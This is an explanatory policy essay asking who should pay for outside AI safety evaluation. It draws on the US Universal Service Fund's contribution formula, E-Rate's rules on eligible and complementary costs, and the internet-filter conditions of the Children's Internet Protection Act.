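# Who pays for AI safety evaluation? What E-Rate and EU universal service rules show about dividing costs

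## How a universal service fund works, and why it is compared with AI safety funding

A universal service fund is a pool of money that subsidises communications for people and places the market serves poorly. The law usually requires telecoms companies to pay into it, and the money funds services such as telephone lines in sparsely populated areas, lower bills for poor households and internet connections for schools. The Universal Service Fund in the United States has paid out about $8 billion a year since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2025).

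AI safety has a similar funding problem. Legislators and some AI companies want outsiders to test AI systems and check their makers' claims, and somebody has to pay the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the money now comes mostly from philanthropy and AI companies, and lists an industry-wide levy among the alternatives. A universal service fund is a levy of that kind, with decades of rules about what the money may buy.

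AI safety funding is not usually compared with a universal service fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) considers how to finance outside bodies that government would license to check AI systems. Its models are the oversight of company auditors, British financial regulation, Meta's appeals board for content decisions, garment-factory safety, air-pollution research and drug review, and they do not include a telecoms fund. Those cases mostly bear on how to keep an examiner independent of the company that pays. The American telecoms fund is more useful for deciding how to divide costs, because its schools programme pays for the connection and leaves the school to provide the computer.

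### Who pays in, who benefits and who runs the fund

While AT&T held a regulated monopoly over American telephony, the government pursued universal service partly through hidden subsidies, with some customers' prices holding down the prices of others. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the hidden subsidies with open payments. Section 254 of the amended Communications Act requires every carrier that provides interstate telecoms services to contribute. Clement (2026), in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, writing for a federal appeals court, describes the four programmes that now spend the money:

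- Lifeline takes a sum, usually $9.25, off the monthly phone bill of a low-income customer.
- High Cost pays carriers to serve rural, island and other expensive areas at prices comparable to those in cities.
- E-Rate discounts communications services for schools and libraries, with larger discounts in rural and low-income areas.
- Rural Health Care lets rural hospitals and clinics buy communications services, including those they need for telemedicine, at roughly urban prices.

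In 2024, High Cost accounted for a little over half of the $8.6 billion in authorised payments, and E-Rate for about 30%. Some carriers both pay the charge and receive High Cost money.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates interstate communications, decides what the fund supports and sets the rate that carriers are charged. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit owned by an association of carriers, runs the fund day to day. It estimates what the programmes will spend, adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts and sends both figures to the FCC. Once the FCC has set the rate, USAC bills the carriers monthly. It also pays out the subsidies and audits the recipients. This arrangement is now in legal doubt because the Fifth Circuit ruled in October 2026 that the FCC had no authority to create USAC. Neenan (2026),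 in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*, reported that the agency had asked the full court to rehear the case.

### Levy, general revenue, fee and voluntary contribution

The carriers' payments are a sector levy, which is a compulsory charge on the companies of one industry. The law reserves the money for a stated purpose. Such a levy differs from other ways of paying for something the public wants.

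General revenue is tax money that passes through a government budget. The people who pay it need no connection to what it funds, and each purpose competes with roads, pensions and other spending whenever the legislature sets the budget. The Universal Service Fund avoids that competition because it runs on carriers' payments and needs no annual appropriation. This gives recipients some security, but it is also why critics in Congress dislike the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that they call the charge a "hidden tax" and that some proposals would put the fund through the ordinary budget.

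Someone who pays a user fee gets a particular service in return. For example, a drug company pays a fee towards the US government's review of its new medicine. A carrier that pays into the Universal Service Fund gets no such service, and its money may be spent connecting a library in a state where it has no customers.

A voluntary contribution is one that the payer can refuse or stop. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, pay towards its running costs on a sliding scale, and brands that do not sign pay nothing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which leading companies would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

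A charge's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. Under the 1996 Act, carriers "contribute", although they have no choice. The US board that oversees the auditors of public companies collects an "accounting support fee", but companies must pay it by law and it supports oversight of the whole profession, so it works as a levy. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* uses the term "hypothecated taxes" for charges that return to the sector they came from, such as the US petrol tax that pays for highways, and mentions AI safety research as something an AI tax could support. A safer test is whether the payer can refuse, whether the payer gets a specific service, and whether the law ties the money to a purpose.

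Every levy also needs a contribution base, the revenue or activity on which the charge falls. For the Universal Service Fund, the base is what carriers collect from end users for interstate and international telecoms services. For an AI levy, Koivula and Tlaie propose charging 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, but the base could also be revenue or computing power. Each choice would put the burden on a somewhat different set of companies.

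### The contribution formula

The FCC recalculates the rate every quarter. It calls the rate the contribution factor, and in its simplest form the rule is:

contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund ÷ projected revenue of the contributing carriers

carrier's payment = carrier's projected revenue × contribution factor

The rate for a universal service fund is set to cover the fund's expenses, whereas an ordinary tax has a fixed rate and revenue that rises or falls.

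The fourth quarter of 2025 shows how it goes in practice. USAC projected expenses of about $2.25 billion, and the FCC proposed a factor of 38.1%. Dividing one by the other suggests a base of about $5.9 billion. The actual base was smaller, because the FCC made adjustments on both sides of the fraction. The FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) contains the full arithmetic:

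| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected expenses | $2.253 billion |
| After subtracting $100 million of unused E-Rate money | $2.153 billion |
| Projected carrier revenue | $7.870 billion |
| After subtracting the $2.153 billion to be collected | $5.717 billion |
| After a further 1% for bills that carriers will not pay (the adjusted base) | $5.660 billion |
| Factor: $2.153 billion ÷ $5.660 billion | 38.05%, rounded up to 38.1% |

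The FCC subtracts $2.153 billion from revenue to avoid levying the charge on money collected to pay it. Carriers may pass the charge on to their customers, and most people encounter the fund as a line on their phone bill. What customers pay on that line counts as carrier revenue.

Suppose a customer buys $10 of interstate calls. The carrier owes the fund 38.1% of that price, or $3.81, and may add up to that amount to the customer's bill. If it adds the full amount, it collects $13.81, and the $3.81 it owes is about 27.6% of that total.

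Under the simple formula, a carrier with $1 million of assessable revenue pays $381,000. If that million includes what customers paid on the surcharge line, USAC applies a "circularity discount", which was about 27.5% that quarter and lowers the bill to about $276,370. As a check, if carriers paid that discounted rate on all $7.870 billion of projected revenue, and 1% of the bills went unpaid, the fund would collect the $2.153 billion it needed.

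Because the expenses are set before the contribution factor, the factor rises when the revenue base shrinks. If carriers had forecast 10% less revenue for that quarter and spending had stayed the same, the factor would have been about 44%. Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that the actual factor was projected to go even higher, to 48.3%, in that quarter of 2027.

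### What there is to pay for in AI safety

Writers on AI safety use "evaluation", "audit" and "monitoring" loosely, but the terms refer to different work. An AI tutor that a school rents for its mathematics classes can illustrate all three.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation", the broadest term, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. For example, before the school signs a contract, a tester might give the tutor several hundred algebra problems and count how often it leads a pupil to a wrong answer.

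An audit is more formal. A qualified examiner reviews an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the conclusion. If the tutor's maker promises to delete pupils' conversations after thirty days, an auditor would inspect the systems, interview the staff and report whether the conversations are deleted on time. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers things that questioning the tutor would not reveal.

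Monitoring means measuring a system once it is in use. For example, the maker may replace the tutor's underlying model halfway through the school year, and ongoing checks of its answers would show whether it had become worse at fractions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides this work into six kinds. For the tutor, these mean checking whether it still teaches correctly, whether it stays online during lessons, whether pupils and teachers can understand what it is doing, whether anyone can attack or misuse it, whether it complies with the law, and whether it benefits pupils over the long run. A computer can check that the tutor is online with almost no human help, but measuring the long-run benefit to pupils would probably require researchers in classrooms.

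AI safety evaluation involves several kinds of cost. Some of the money goes on AI safety tooling (the software, test environments, datasets and monitoring systems that examiners use) and the computing power to run it. Evaluation also requires specialists in AI, in security and in the field where the system works, such as education for an AI tutor. Rao and colleagues list hiring people with AI skills among the difficulties of monitoring. Access adds to the cost because an auditor may need to see a model's internal workings, training records and minutes of safety decisions, and the company then has to provide secure facilities, legal agreements and its engineers' time. Less visible costs include investigating incidents, retesting when the system changes, writing up results for non-specialists, and administering whatever fund pays for the work.

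### The costs a fund leaves out

A legislature could build an AI safety fund around tooling, much as the United States built E-Rate around internet connections. Software licences and computing time are easy to define, price and check on an invoice. A good examiner's hours are harder to specify in advance, and the cooperation of a company's engineers is harder still. Under such funds, an eligible cost is one that the rules allow the fund to pay, in whole or in part. A complementary cost is one that the fund does not pay but without which the subsidised thing is of little use. For E-Rate, most computers and teacher training are complementary costs. A fund that covers only eligible costs leaves open the question of who should pay the complementary ones.

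Calling the Universal Service Fund a precedent for AI could mean that it provides a legal basis, an administrative design or a principle for dividing costs. The same argument can work for one of these and fail for another.

The universal service fund offers little legal basis for charging AI companies. Section 254 requires telecoms carriers to contribute, and training an AI model does not make a company a carrier. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI companies pay, which is why Kalkar and colleagues call for legislation. However, the Supreme Court upheld the fund in June 2025, which shows that a levy of this general kind can survive a constitutional challenge.

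The administrative design is easier to borrow. A regulator sets the rate from a published budget, a separate body sends the bills, and the companies that pay do not individually decide who receives the money. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar separation for AI, with a fund administrator that collects the fees and assigns the examiners. They would also bar AI companies from any part in governing it. By their standard, copying the telecoms arrangement exactly would be a mistake, because carriers own USAC.

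E-Rate's rule for dividing costs is that the common fund pays for the connection and the recipient pays for the rest. A voluntary fund or an ordinary government grant could adopt this rule without the statute or USAC. Whether it suits AI depends on who the recipient is and what it wants. A school wants its connection to be useful, so it has reason to buy computers and train teachers. An AI company facing an audit controls some of the most important resources the audit needs, including access to its systems and staff time, and may benefit from supplying less of them.

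## E-Rate: what the fund pays for and what schools must find themselves

Under E-Rate, schools still pay part of the price of their connection, as well as paying for laptops, learning software and most teacher training. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, put the programme's spending at around $2.5 billion a year, according to THE Journal's *FCC to Conduct 'Top-to-Bottom' Review of E-Rate Program* (2026). Meltzer (2026) ranks E-Rate as the fifth-largest source of federal funding for American schools in *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut*.

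### From the 1996 Act to the 1997 order

Congress wrote only part of the rule that divides these costs. Section 254(h) of the Communications Act, added in 1996, requires carriers to supply schools and libraries with certain services for educational purposes, at lower prices than other customers pay. It also requires the FCC to write rules that "enhance" the access of classrooms and libraries to advanced telecommunications and information services. Neither requirement mentions cabling, routers or laptops. A separate subsection lets the FCC designate "additional services" for schools and libraries, and the agency relied on that phrase to cover more than telephone lines.

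In 1997 the FCC set discounts of 20% to 90% on telecoms services, internet access and internal connections, and capped the total at $2.25 billion a year. Internal connections are the wiring and equipment that carry data from where the line enters a building to the rooms where people use it. An item qualified if it was an essential element in transmitting information within the school or library. Routers qualified because data could not reach the classroom without them, but laptops did not, because they are where the data ends up. Most software and nearly all teacher training also failed to qualify because they weren't essential to transmission, even if a school needed them.

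Some members of Congress thought even this was too generous, and that the inside wiring and the $2.25 billion would take money from the other purposes of universal service.

The FCC also requires schools to use the connection primarily for activities that are "integral, immediate, and proximate to the education of students". It presumes that anything done on school property meets this standard, so schools don't have to show that students learned from a particular use of the internet.

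### Why the court let a telecoms levy pay for internet access

Telephone companies and several states challenged the new system in *Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel v. FCC*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 1999. GTE, then a large telephone company, objected to the discounts on internet access and inside wiring. It argued that the law allowed discounts only on "telecommunications services", and the FCC had conceded that neither was one.

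The FCC based its answer on a difference in wording. Congress wrote "telecommunications services" when dealing with rural hospitals, but only "services" when dealing with schools. The FCC took the difference to be deliberate, which would leave it free to designate other kinds of services.

The judges thought GTE had the better reading because both the heading of section 254(h) and the House and Senate report explaining the final bill refer to telecoms services. They also worried that the FCC's reading had no limit. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer could not explain why it would exclude satellite television or even janitorial services.

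But the court found the statute ambiguous. Other parts of the Act directed the FCC to take account of advances in information technology, and the same congressional report described people browsing library collections through their schools, which suggests internet access. Under *Chevron* deference, courts at that time accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law even when they would have read it differently. The court therefore upheld the discounts. It also rejected GTE's separate argument that cabling is a good, not a service, because installing and maintaining telephone lines had always counted as a service.

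The carriers' payments also raised a constitutional problem. If they were really a tax, Congress might have improperly given its taxing power to an agency, or the Act might have needed to start in the House of Representatives as a revenue bill. The court had already dealt with a similar complaint from Celpage, a paging company that said its contributions would support services of no benefit to it. The court accepted the FCC's reply that a larger telephone network gives paging companies more places to do business. The judges admitted that school internet access had a weaker connection to the telephone network than paging did and called the question close, but they found the doubts too slight to overturn the FCC's reading. One of the three judges declined to join that part of the analysis because the parties had not argued it.

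The court also let the FCC pay companies other than telecoms carriers to supply internet access and wiring. The FCC could therefore raise money from one industry and spend some of it in another.

This precedent is weaker than it was. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so courts must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves. The Fifth Circuit has already said the best reading was against the FCC. In *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), a formal request for public comment, the FCC asks whether its old interpretation is still lawful and whether it should reconsider it.

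Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former FCC commissioner, wants a much narrower programme. He argues that a carrier should give the school a discount and then recover the money, and that the law does not let the fund pay schools directly. He also doubts that the law allows larger discounts for poorer schools. A coalition of library, school and teachers' organisations replies that Congress ordered the FCC to support schools and gave it no power to stop. The FCC has left both questions open, but notes that an agency that cannot end a programme may still be able to shrink it.

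The dispute matters for an AI levy because American courts no longer defer to an agency's view of what a vague statute allows the money to buy. If Congress wanted the levy to pay for examiners' time as well as their software, it would be safer to name both in the law.

### Two categories, discounts and budgets

E-Rate now sorts eligible costs into two categories. Category One brings the connection to the building and Category Two spreads it through the building.

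| | Category One | Category Two |
|---|---|---|
| Typical purchases | Leased fibre, satellite service, monthly internet access | Cabling, switches, routers, wireless access points |
| Discount | 20% to 90% | 20% to 85% |
| Spending limit | No fixed budget, but the purchase must be cost-effective | A budget for each five-year period |
| Requests for the 2025 funding year | $1.806 billion | $1.418 billion |

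The size of the discount depends on how many pupils are poor enough to qualify for the National School Lunch Program and on whether the school is rural. The lower ceiling for Category Two raises the poorest schools' share of the bill by half, from 10% to 15%.

Schools normally have to invite competing bids before they apply. Making schools pay a share would do little on its own to prevent waste, since a school that pays only 10% of the bill has little reason to negotiate a lower price.

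Category Two also has budgets, which the FCC adopted in 2014 and made permanent in 2019. For 2026 to 2030, the FCC's *FY2026 FY2030 Category Two Budget Cycle* (2025) raised the school budget from $167 to $201.57 per student, an increase of about 21% for inflation. It also raised the library budget from $4.50 to $5.43 per square foot.

These budgets limit the total pre-discount price of what a school may buy with E-Rate's help, so the fund always pays less than the full budget.

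Even a very small school needs a router and some cabling, so the budget also has a floor. USAC's *Category Two Budgets* puts it at $30,175, or $66,385 for Tribal libraries. The $30,175 floor helps any school with fewer than 150 students. In USAC's example, a district has three schools with 50, 100 and 200 students. The two smaller schools each get the floor and the largest gets $40,314, for a total of $100,664. Without the floor, the district would get about $70,550 at $201.57 per student.

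A district can move its budget between schools as it sees fit. The budget stays the same for all five years unless enrolment grows and the district asks for a recalculation. The formula doesn't include a building's age or the state of its wiring, so a new school and an old, badly wired one with the same number of students start with the same budget.

### Which software counts

The difference between carrying data and using it is hard to apply to software. The eligible services list in the FCC's *Modernizing the E-Rate Program for Schools and Libraries* (2025), which covers the funding year from July 2026, includes software that supports eligible network equipment. A licence to run a wireless controller is eligible because the school's Wi-Fi will not work properly without it. Email, educational content and applications are not eligible. An AI tutor would also be ineligible, even though it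 might be the school's main reason for wanting a better network.

The same principle applies to security software, where the fund covers a basic firewall but not the more advanced kinds.

The FCC changed how it classifies some of this software for 2026. Until then, bug fixes, security patches and technical help by telephone or online counted as basic maintenance, a part of Category Two. Other software licences counted as internal connections, along with the equipment they ran on. Vendors often sold both in one package, and schools had to classify each part before they asked for bids. A mistake could break the bidding rules. *FY2026 ESL Adopted* (Perloff, 2025), a summary from an alliance of state E-Rate coordinators, reports that the confusion led to frequent refusals of funding.

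All of these items now count as internal connections, and so do changes that a technician makes remotely to a network's settings. Settings changes made in person still count as basic maintenance, as do physical repairs.

The new classification also affects when the school gets its money. Suppose a school pays $9,000 in advance for three years of security patches. Under the old treatment, it could claim the discount on only $3,000 each year. It can now claim on the full $9,000 in the year it pays. Los Angeles Unified School District told the FCC that this would help it negotiate longer and cheaper contracts.

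The FCC said the change did not make any new software eligible. It had only stopped asking schools to separate two kinds of software that vendors sold together and that served the same equipment.

Physical maintenance works differently, because the fund pays only for work actually done. A school that buys a repair contract can claim nothing if nothing breaks. The exception is a manufacturer's warranty of up to three years that comes with the equipment at no separate price, which the school can leave in the cost of the equipment. A warranty sold separately is ineligible.

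### Outside contractors and the school's own staff

E-Rate pays for some labour, including installation and the design and project management that go with it. It also covers basic instruction in using equipment if the contract for that equipment includes it. The fund can pay for a contractor to show a school's technician how to operate a new wireless controller, but the school must pay for a course on teaching fractions with online tools.

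The salaries of a school's own staff are never eligible for E-Rate funding, whatever they do. But hiring an outside firm to run the school's internal network is eligible as a "managed internal broadband service". The firm may lease its own equipment to the school or look after equipment the school already has.

This gives schools a reason to outsource. Suppose a school spends $20,000 a year on a technician's time running the Wi-Fi, none of which the fund covers. If a contractor charges $30,000 a year for the same work and the school has an 80% discount, the school pays $6,000 and the fund pays $24,000. The work costs $10,000 more in total, but the school saves $14,000. Over five years, the contract would use $150,000 of the school's Category Two budget, leaving less for equipment, but the school might still find it worthwhile.

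Whether the fund pays for network monitoring depends on the kind of contract. Round-the-clock monitoring is ineligible when a school buys it as basic maintenance, but the fund will pay for monitoring under a managed service contract because the definition of a managed service includes it.

In *Wireline Competition Bureau Seeks Comment on Proposed Eligible Services List* (2026), published in June for the 2027 funding year, the FCC asks how to prevent managed services from supplementing a school's technology department, since the fund does not pay for staff. It also asks how to find out what a managed contract contains, since a vendor can include ineligible equipment and services in a single monthly price.

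One remedy the FCC has suggested is to pay only for hours worked and require a record of each job, which would bring managed services close to the rule for repairs. It could also make schools compare the price of a managed contract with that of buying the network outright, because some contracts may cost more than the network is worth. Schools that own their equipment might have to use basic maintenance instead of managed services. The FCC also asks whether to limit managed services to schools and libraries of a certain size or drop them altogether.

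Meter, a company that sells networks, told the FCC in 2025 that a managed service should mean guaranteed results, such as a network that stays up and meets security standards. By this reasoning, counting hours makes little sense because a well-run network may need very few of them. The argument has some merit, but guaranteed results are harder to price. An auditor can check whether a technician worked for six hours more easily than whether $30,000 was a fair price for a year without interruptions.

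A fund for AI evaluation would have the same problem if it paid for outside contractors but not salaries, because companies could choose whether to contract out skilled work or hire people to do it.

### Splitting the price of a mixed product

Many products contain both eligible and ineligible parts. The FCC handles these through cost allocation, in which the applicant subtracts the price of the ineligible part from its request and applies the discount to the rest.

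Suppose a managed Wi-Fi contract costs $50,000 and includes an $8,000 server for storing pupils' work. The only servers that E-Rate supports are those needed for caching, which means keeping copies of recently used material close at hand so that it loads faster. This one is ineligible. With an 80% discount, the bill divides as follows:

| | Price | Fund pays | School pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible part | $42,000 | $33,600 | $8,400 |
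| Server | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $33,600 | $16,400 |

The school has an 80% discount but pays almost 33% of the contract.

The calculation is easy if the vendor states a price for the server, but harder when one piece of equipment does two jobs. For example, a $4,000 network switch may connect classroom access points and security cameras, with a quarter of its ports serving the cameras. A school that divides the price by port would claim the discount on $3,000. But the cameras may use more or less than a quarter of the switch's capacity, and the switch might have cost almost the same without them.

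Several commenters asked the FCC to relax its cost allocation rule for 2026. The disputed items included camera ports and backup batteries. The FCC declined because it was considering the issue in another proceeding.

Allocation can also depend on where people use a service. If a school lets pupils use an E-Rate connection away from its grounds, it must exclude the cost of that use, even if the pupils are doing homework. The FCC briefly allowed some off-campus uses, then reversed itself in 2025.

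Cost allocation keeps the fund from paying for ineligible purchases, but separating them from eligible ones also costs money. Somebody has to obtain the prices, choose a method and keep the records. The fund does not pay for this work either, since consultants' fees for helping with applications are ineligible.

### What a school must promise to provide

The FCC's rules, at 47 CFR 54.504, require an applicant to certify that it has secured the other resources it needs to use the service effectively, including computers, training, software, maintenance and electrical connections. The applicant must also have secured the money for its share of the discounted bill.

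E-Rate deals with complementary costs through this promise, but it does not set a number of computers per pupil or hours of training per teacher. A school can sign the certification whether it has one shared trolley of laptops or a laptop for every child.

Schools once had to prepare a technology plan as well. The 1997 order required the plan to assess the school's equipment and explain how the technology would serve its teaching. An outside body, preferably the state government, had to approve the plan, which in theory let it check whether the computers and training existed.

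The planning requirement did not work very well. A House of Representatives subcommittee that investigated E-Rate in the early 2000s found that reviewers had accepted inadequate plans and that equipment had gone unused as a result. Critics often cite Puerto Rico, where $101 million of equipment served nine schools. The FCC dropped the last of the planning requirement in its 2014 overhaul but kept the certification.

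The Puerto Rican case is extreme, and bad management may explain more of it than the funding rule does. Still, it shows how little a promise is worth if nobody checks it before the money is paid. USAC audits some recipients, but only after the cabling has been installed.

### A school of 1,000 students

A school with 1,000 full-time students and an 80% discount shows how these rules combine. Its Category Two budget for 2026 to 2030 is:

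1,000 × $201.57 = $201,570

If the school spends the whole budget on eligible equipment and services, the fund pays 80%, or $161,256, and the school pays $40,314. That is about $32 per student per year from the fund and $8 from the school. If the discount were 20%, the fund would pay $40,314 and the school $161,256.

The school can draw the $161,256 subsidy only by paying its own share of the cost of eligible equipment. If it could spare only $20,000, it could buy $100,000 of equipment and would leave about half of its budget unused. If it wanted a better network costing $250,000, it would pay all of the cost above $201,570, raising its total payment from $40,314 to $88,744.

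The table below adds three complementary costs and an internet connection under Category One. The Category Two figures follow from the E-Rate rules, but the other prices are illustrative assumptions: $2,000 a month for internet access, one $300 laptop per student, $60,000 a year for a technician, and $10,000 a year for teacher training.

| Cost over five years | Total | Fund pays | School pays |
|---|---|---|---|
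| Internal network (Category Two) | $201,570 | $161,256 | $40,314 |
| Internet access (Category One) | $120,000 | $96,000 | $24,000 |
| Laptops | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Technician | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Teacher training | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $971,570 | $257,256 | $714,314 |

On these assumptions, the fund pays 80% of the connection and about 26% of what the school needs to use it. The fund's share would be different for a school that bought cheaper laptops or already had a technician, but the headline discount would overstate that share for almost any school.

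The discount also reduces inequality between schools less than it seems to. A poor school gets a larger discount on its network than a rich one, but neither gets money for laptops or technicians. If those make up most of the bill, the poor school still has to pay most of it from a smaller budget.

### What the subsidy achieved

In the mid-1990s, before E-Rate existed, Russell Rothstein and Lee McKnight, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled the cost of putting American schools online. They concluded that telecoms lines and services would account for only a small share, with equipment, support and training making up much of the rest. The 1997 order therefore left schools with most of the expense by design.

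Surveys by the US Department of Education found that the share of public schools with internet access rose from 35% in 1994 to 95% in 1999, while the share of classrooms with access rose from 3% to 63%. E-Rate cannot account for all of this growth, because schools were already connecting before it began to pay out in 1998.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan estimated E-Rate's effect by using records from California's public schools between 1996 and 2000, when some schools qualified for much larger discounts than others. They estimated that by the end of the period, schools had about 68% more internet-connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without E-Rate. They found no measurable effect on pupils' achievement.

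Later research has not settled whether E-Rate improves students' results. Michael Ward's statistical analysis of Texas school districts associated the programme with better test scores, graduation rates and college admissions. Thomas Hazlett and co-authors found no evidence that the subsidies improved scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, in North Carolina's public high schools. The Californian study has the clearest result on internet connections, but it covers only the programme's first two years or so, when many teachers would have been new to the internet.

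The Californian evidence shows that subsidising internet connections produced more of them, but exam results did not automatically improve. Schools may have lacked laptops and training, which would support the argument about complementary costs, but the studies do not show that this was the cause. It is also possible that schools had both and that internet access did little for test scores anyway.

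The FCC cites an estimate from EducationSuperHighway, a non-profit that campaigned for school broadband, that 99.3% of American schools now have a high-speed connection. But in the latest comprehensive data, only 74% of school districts met the FCC's short-term goal of one gigabit per second for every 1,000 students. The agency asks whether E-Rate has achieved its purpose and should shrink or end.

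The FCC also says that more screen time in class may be harming pupils. It cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which students who used devices at school for five to seven hours a day scored 12 points lower in mathematics than those who used them for three to five hours. The analysis compares students and does not measure the effect of E-Rate. The fund does not buy the devices, so a cut in the subsidy would affect them only indirectly, by making the network more expensive to run.

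Low demand is another part of the case for shrinking the programme. Schools and libraries asked for about $3.5 billion for the 2026 funding year, well below the $5.2 billion cap. Most of them may have what they need, but the total leaves out some needs because requests cover only eligible costs and commit the applicant to paying a share. It does not include laptops, for example, or a new network for a school that cannot afford its part. The FCC asks whether schools have connectivity needs that the programme does not cover.

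A network also needs funding after it is built. NPR's *No internet, no screen time?* (2026) describes San Bernardino County in California, where 33 school districts share more than 20,000 square miles. The county has built its network from the edge of Los Angeles to the state's eastern border, but there are still monthly bills for internet access.

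## Internet filters: a safety tool that schools must have and E-Rate does not fund

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, requires schools to have an internet filter to get the E-Rate discount on internet access, but E-Rate pays nothing towards the filter. By contrast, schools that take E-Rate money can decide how many laptops to buy and how much training to give their teachers.

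### What schools and libraries have to do

The filtering requirement applies to schools and libraries that get E-Rate discounts on internet access or internal connections. Those that get discounts only on telecommunications services are exempt, so in 2001 a library could get discounted telephone lines without filtering its computers. The exemption is worth less now because the FCC began phasing down discounts on voice services in 2014.

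Each year, a recipient must certify that it enforces an internet safety policy that includes a filter, which the Act calls a "technology protection measure". The filter must block obscene images and child pornography for everyone. For users under 17, it must also block images "harmful to minors", meaning sexual images that are patently offensive for children and have no serious value for them. The Act does not require schools to filter text, and the FCC decided in 2011 that they need not block social networks.

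Every computer with internet access needs a filter, though staff can switch it off for an adult doing research or anything else lawful. Libraries wanted an exemption for computers that only staff use, which would have saved them money. The FCC rejected the idea in *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2001), the order that put the Act into practice, because the Act makes no such distinction. It suggested that recipients raise the point when negotiating the price of a filter.

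Software meets only part of the duty. The written policy must also deal with hacking, children's safety in email and chat rooms, and the disclosure of their personal information. Before adopting it, the school or library must give public notice and hold at least one public meeting. Schools must also monitor what pupils do online and, since a 2008 change in the law, teach them how to behave there. This takes staff time, which E-Rate does not fund either.

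A recipient that knowingly fails to certify gets no discounts until it certifies. One that certifies and then knowingly breaks its promise must repay the discounts for the period it was out of compliance, though it can become eligible again by complying. In 2001, USAC normally recovered misspent money from the company that supplied the service, but the Act makes the school or library repay the money for breaches of the filtering rules.

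### Why the fund does not pay for filters

The Act allowed recipients to spend federal grants under the Elementary and Secondary Education Act and the Library Services and Technology Act on filters. The FCC read these two sources as a complete list, which ruled out discounts from the universal service fund. Several commenters asked the FCC to make filters eligible anyway, but it replied that it had no power to change what Congress had written.

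Funds For Learning, a consultancy that helps schools with E-Rate, asked the FCC to define internal connections as whatever was necessary to bring information that the Act permitted into the classroom. Under the new law, a school with discounted internet access could not properly put a pupil online without a filter, so the filter was arguably as necessary as a router. The FCC rejected this too as contrary to the Act. It also refused to pay for state agencies' administrative and outreach work, because this was not a service E-Rate could discount.

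These reasons are all legal. The FCC did not argue that filters would cost the fund too much, or that schools could easily afford them. The result is a little odd, because E-Rate helps schools buy basic firewalls against intruders but not filters that block pornography.

The two grant programmes draw on general revenue, so Congress did provide public money for filters outside the telecoms levy. But both programmes already existed, and a school that spent its grant on a filter had less left for other things. Schools could not avoid the duty by relying on the education grants either, because the filtering law also covered schools receiving federal technology money under the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, as Trotter reported in *FCC Issues Rules for Filtering Access to Internet Sites* (2001).

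### What the FCC decided not to check

Most commenters on the draft rules in 2001 doubted that any filter could block everything the Act covered, and expected filters to block some images that the Act allowed. One proposal would have required schools to certify that their filters worked. Another would have required them to count how often users tried to reach prohibited images, how often the filter stopped them, and how often it blocked something harmless.

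The FCC adopted neither, saying that the Act did not require such measures and that they would burden schools and libraries. It also declined to make recipients post the name of their filter's supplier or tell the public how to complain. It presumed that Congress did not mean to punish anyone who made a reasonable, good-faith effort.

The FCC expected that it would "rarely, if ever" need to look beyond a recipient's certification. It thought the risk of losing discounts, along with complaints from parents and library users, would be enough to make recipients comply. But the FCC did not give parents the information they needed to complain, which may have weakened this argument.

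Congress wanted some evidence on whether filters worked, so the *Children's Internet Protection Act* required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms policy, to begin evaluating them within 18 months. This was a study of the technology in general, not a check on individual schools.

Good figures on the cost of compliance are also scarce. In 2001 the FCC estimated that certifying would take one minute, enough time to read the form and tick a box. School administrators objected that the preparation took much longer. The FCC replied that the Act required that preparation and that its own rules added only the checkbox. In 2026 the FCC was still asking schools what filtering costs.

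### The libraries that turned the money down

The American Library Association challenged the Act as it applied to libraries, arguing that it made them restrict material that adults have a right to see. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Four of the six justices in the majority reasoned that the filter was a condition of a subsidy, that Congress may decide what its money supports, and that a library can offer unfiltered computers at its own expense. The other two put more weight on how easily an adult could have the filter switched off. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that a threat to withhold a benefit can restrict speech as effectively as a penalty.

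Libraries' freedom to refuse E-Rate money helped the Act survive, but it also let many of them avoid the filter requirement. The library researchers Charles McClure and Paul Jaeger reported in 2009 that about a third of public libraries had given up the money rather than install filters.

Some of these libraries objected to filtering on principle, but for others it may have cost more than the discount was worth. Suppose a small library pays $2,000 a year for internet access and qualifies for a 60% discount, worth $1,200. If a filter and the staff time to manage it cost $1,500 a year, the library saves $300 by going without both the discount and the filter. The school of 1,000 students in the earlier example spent $24,000 a year on internet access and had an 80% discount, so refusing would cost it $19,200 a year, not counting E-Rate support for its internal network. A condition like this works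 best on recipients that depend heavily on the subsidy.

This would be a serious weakness in AI. If a government offered cheap computing power to companies that agreed to outside safety tests, start-ups might accept, but the largest developers, which may well have the systems that most need testing, could buy their own computing power and decline the tests. A legal duty to undergo the tests would cover those developers too, whoever paid for the testing.

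### The 2026 proposal

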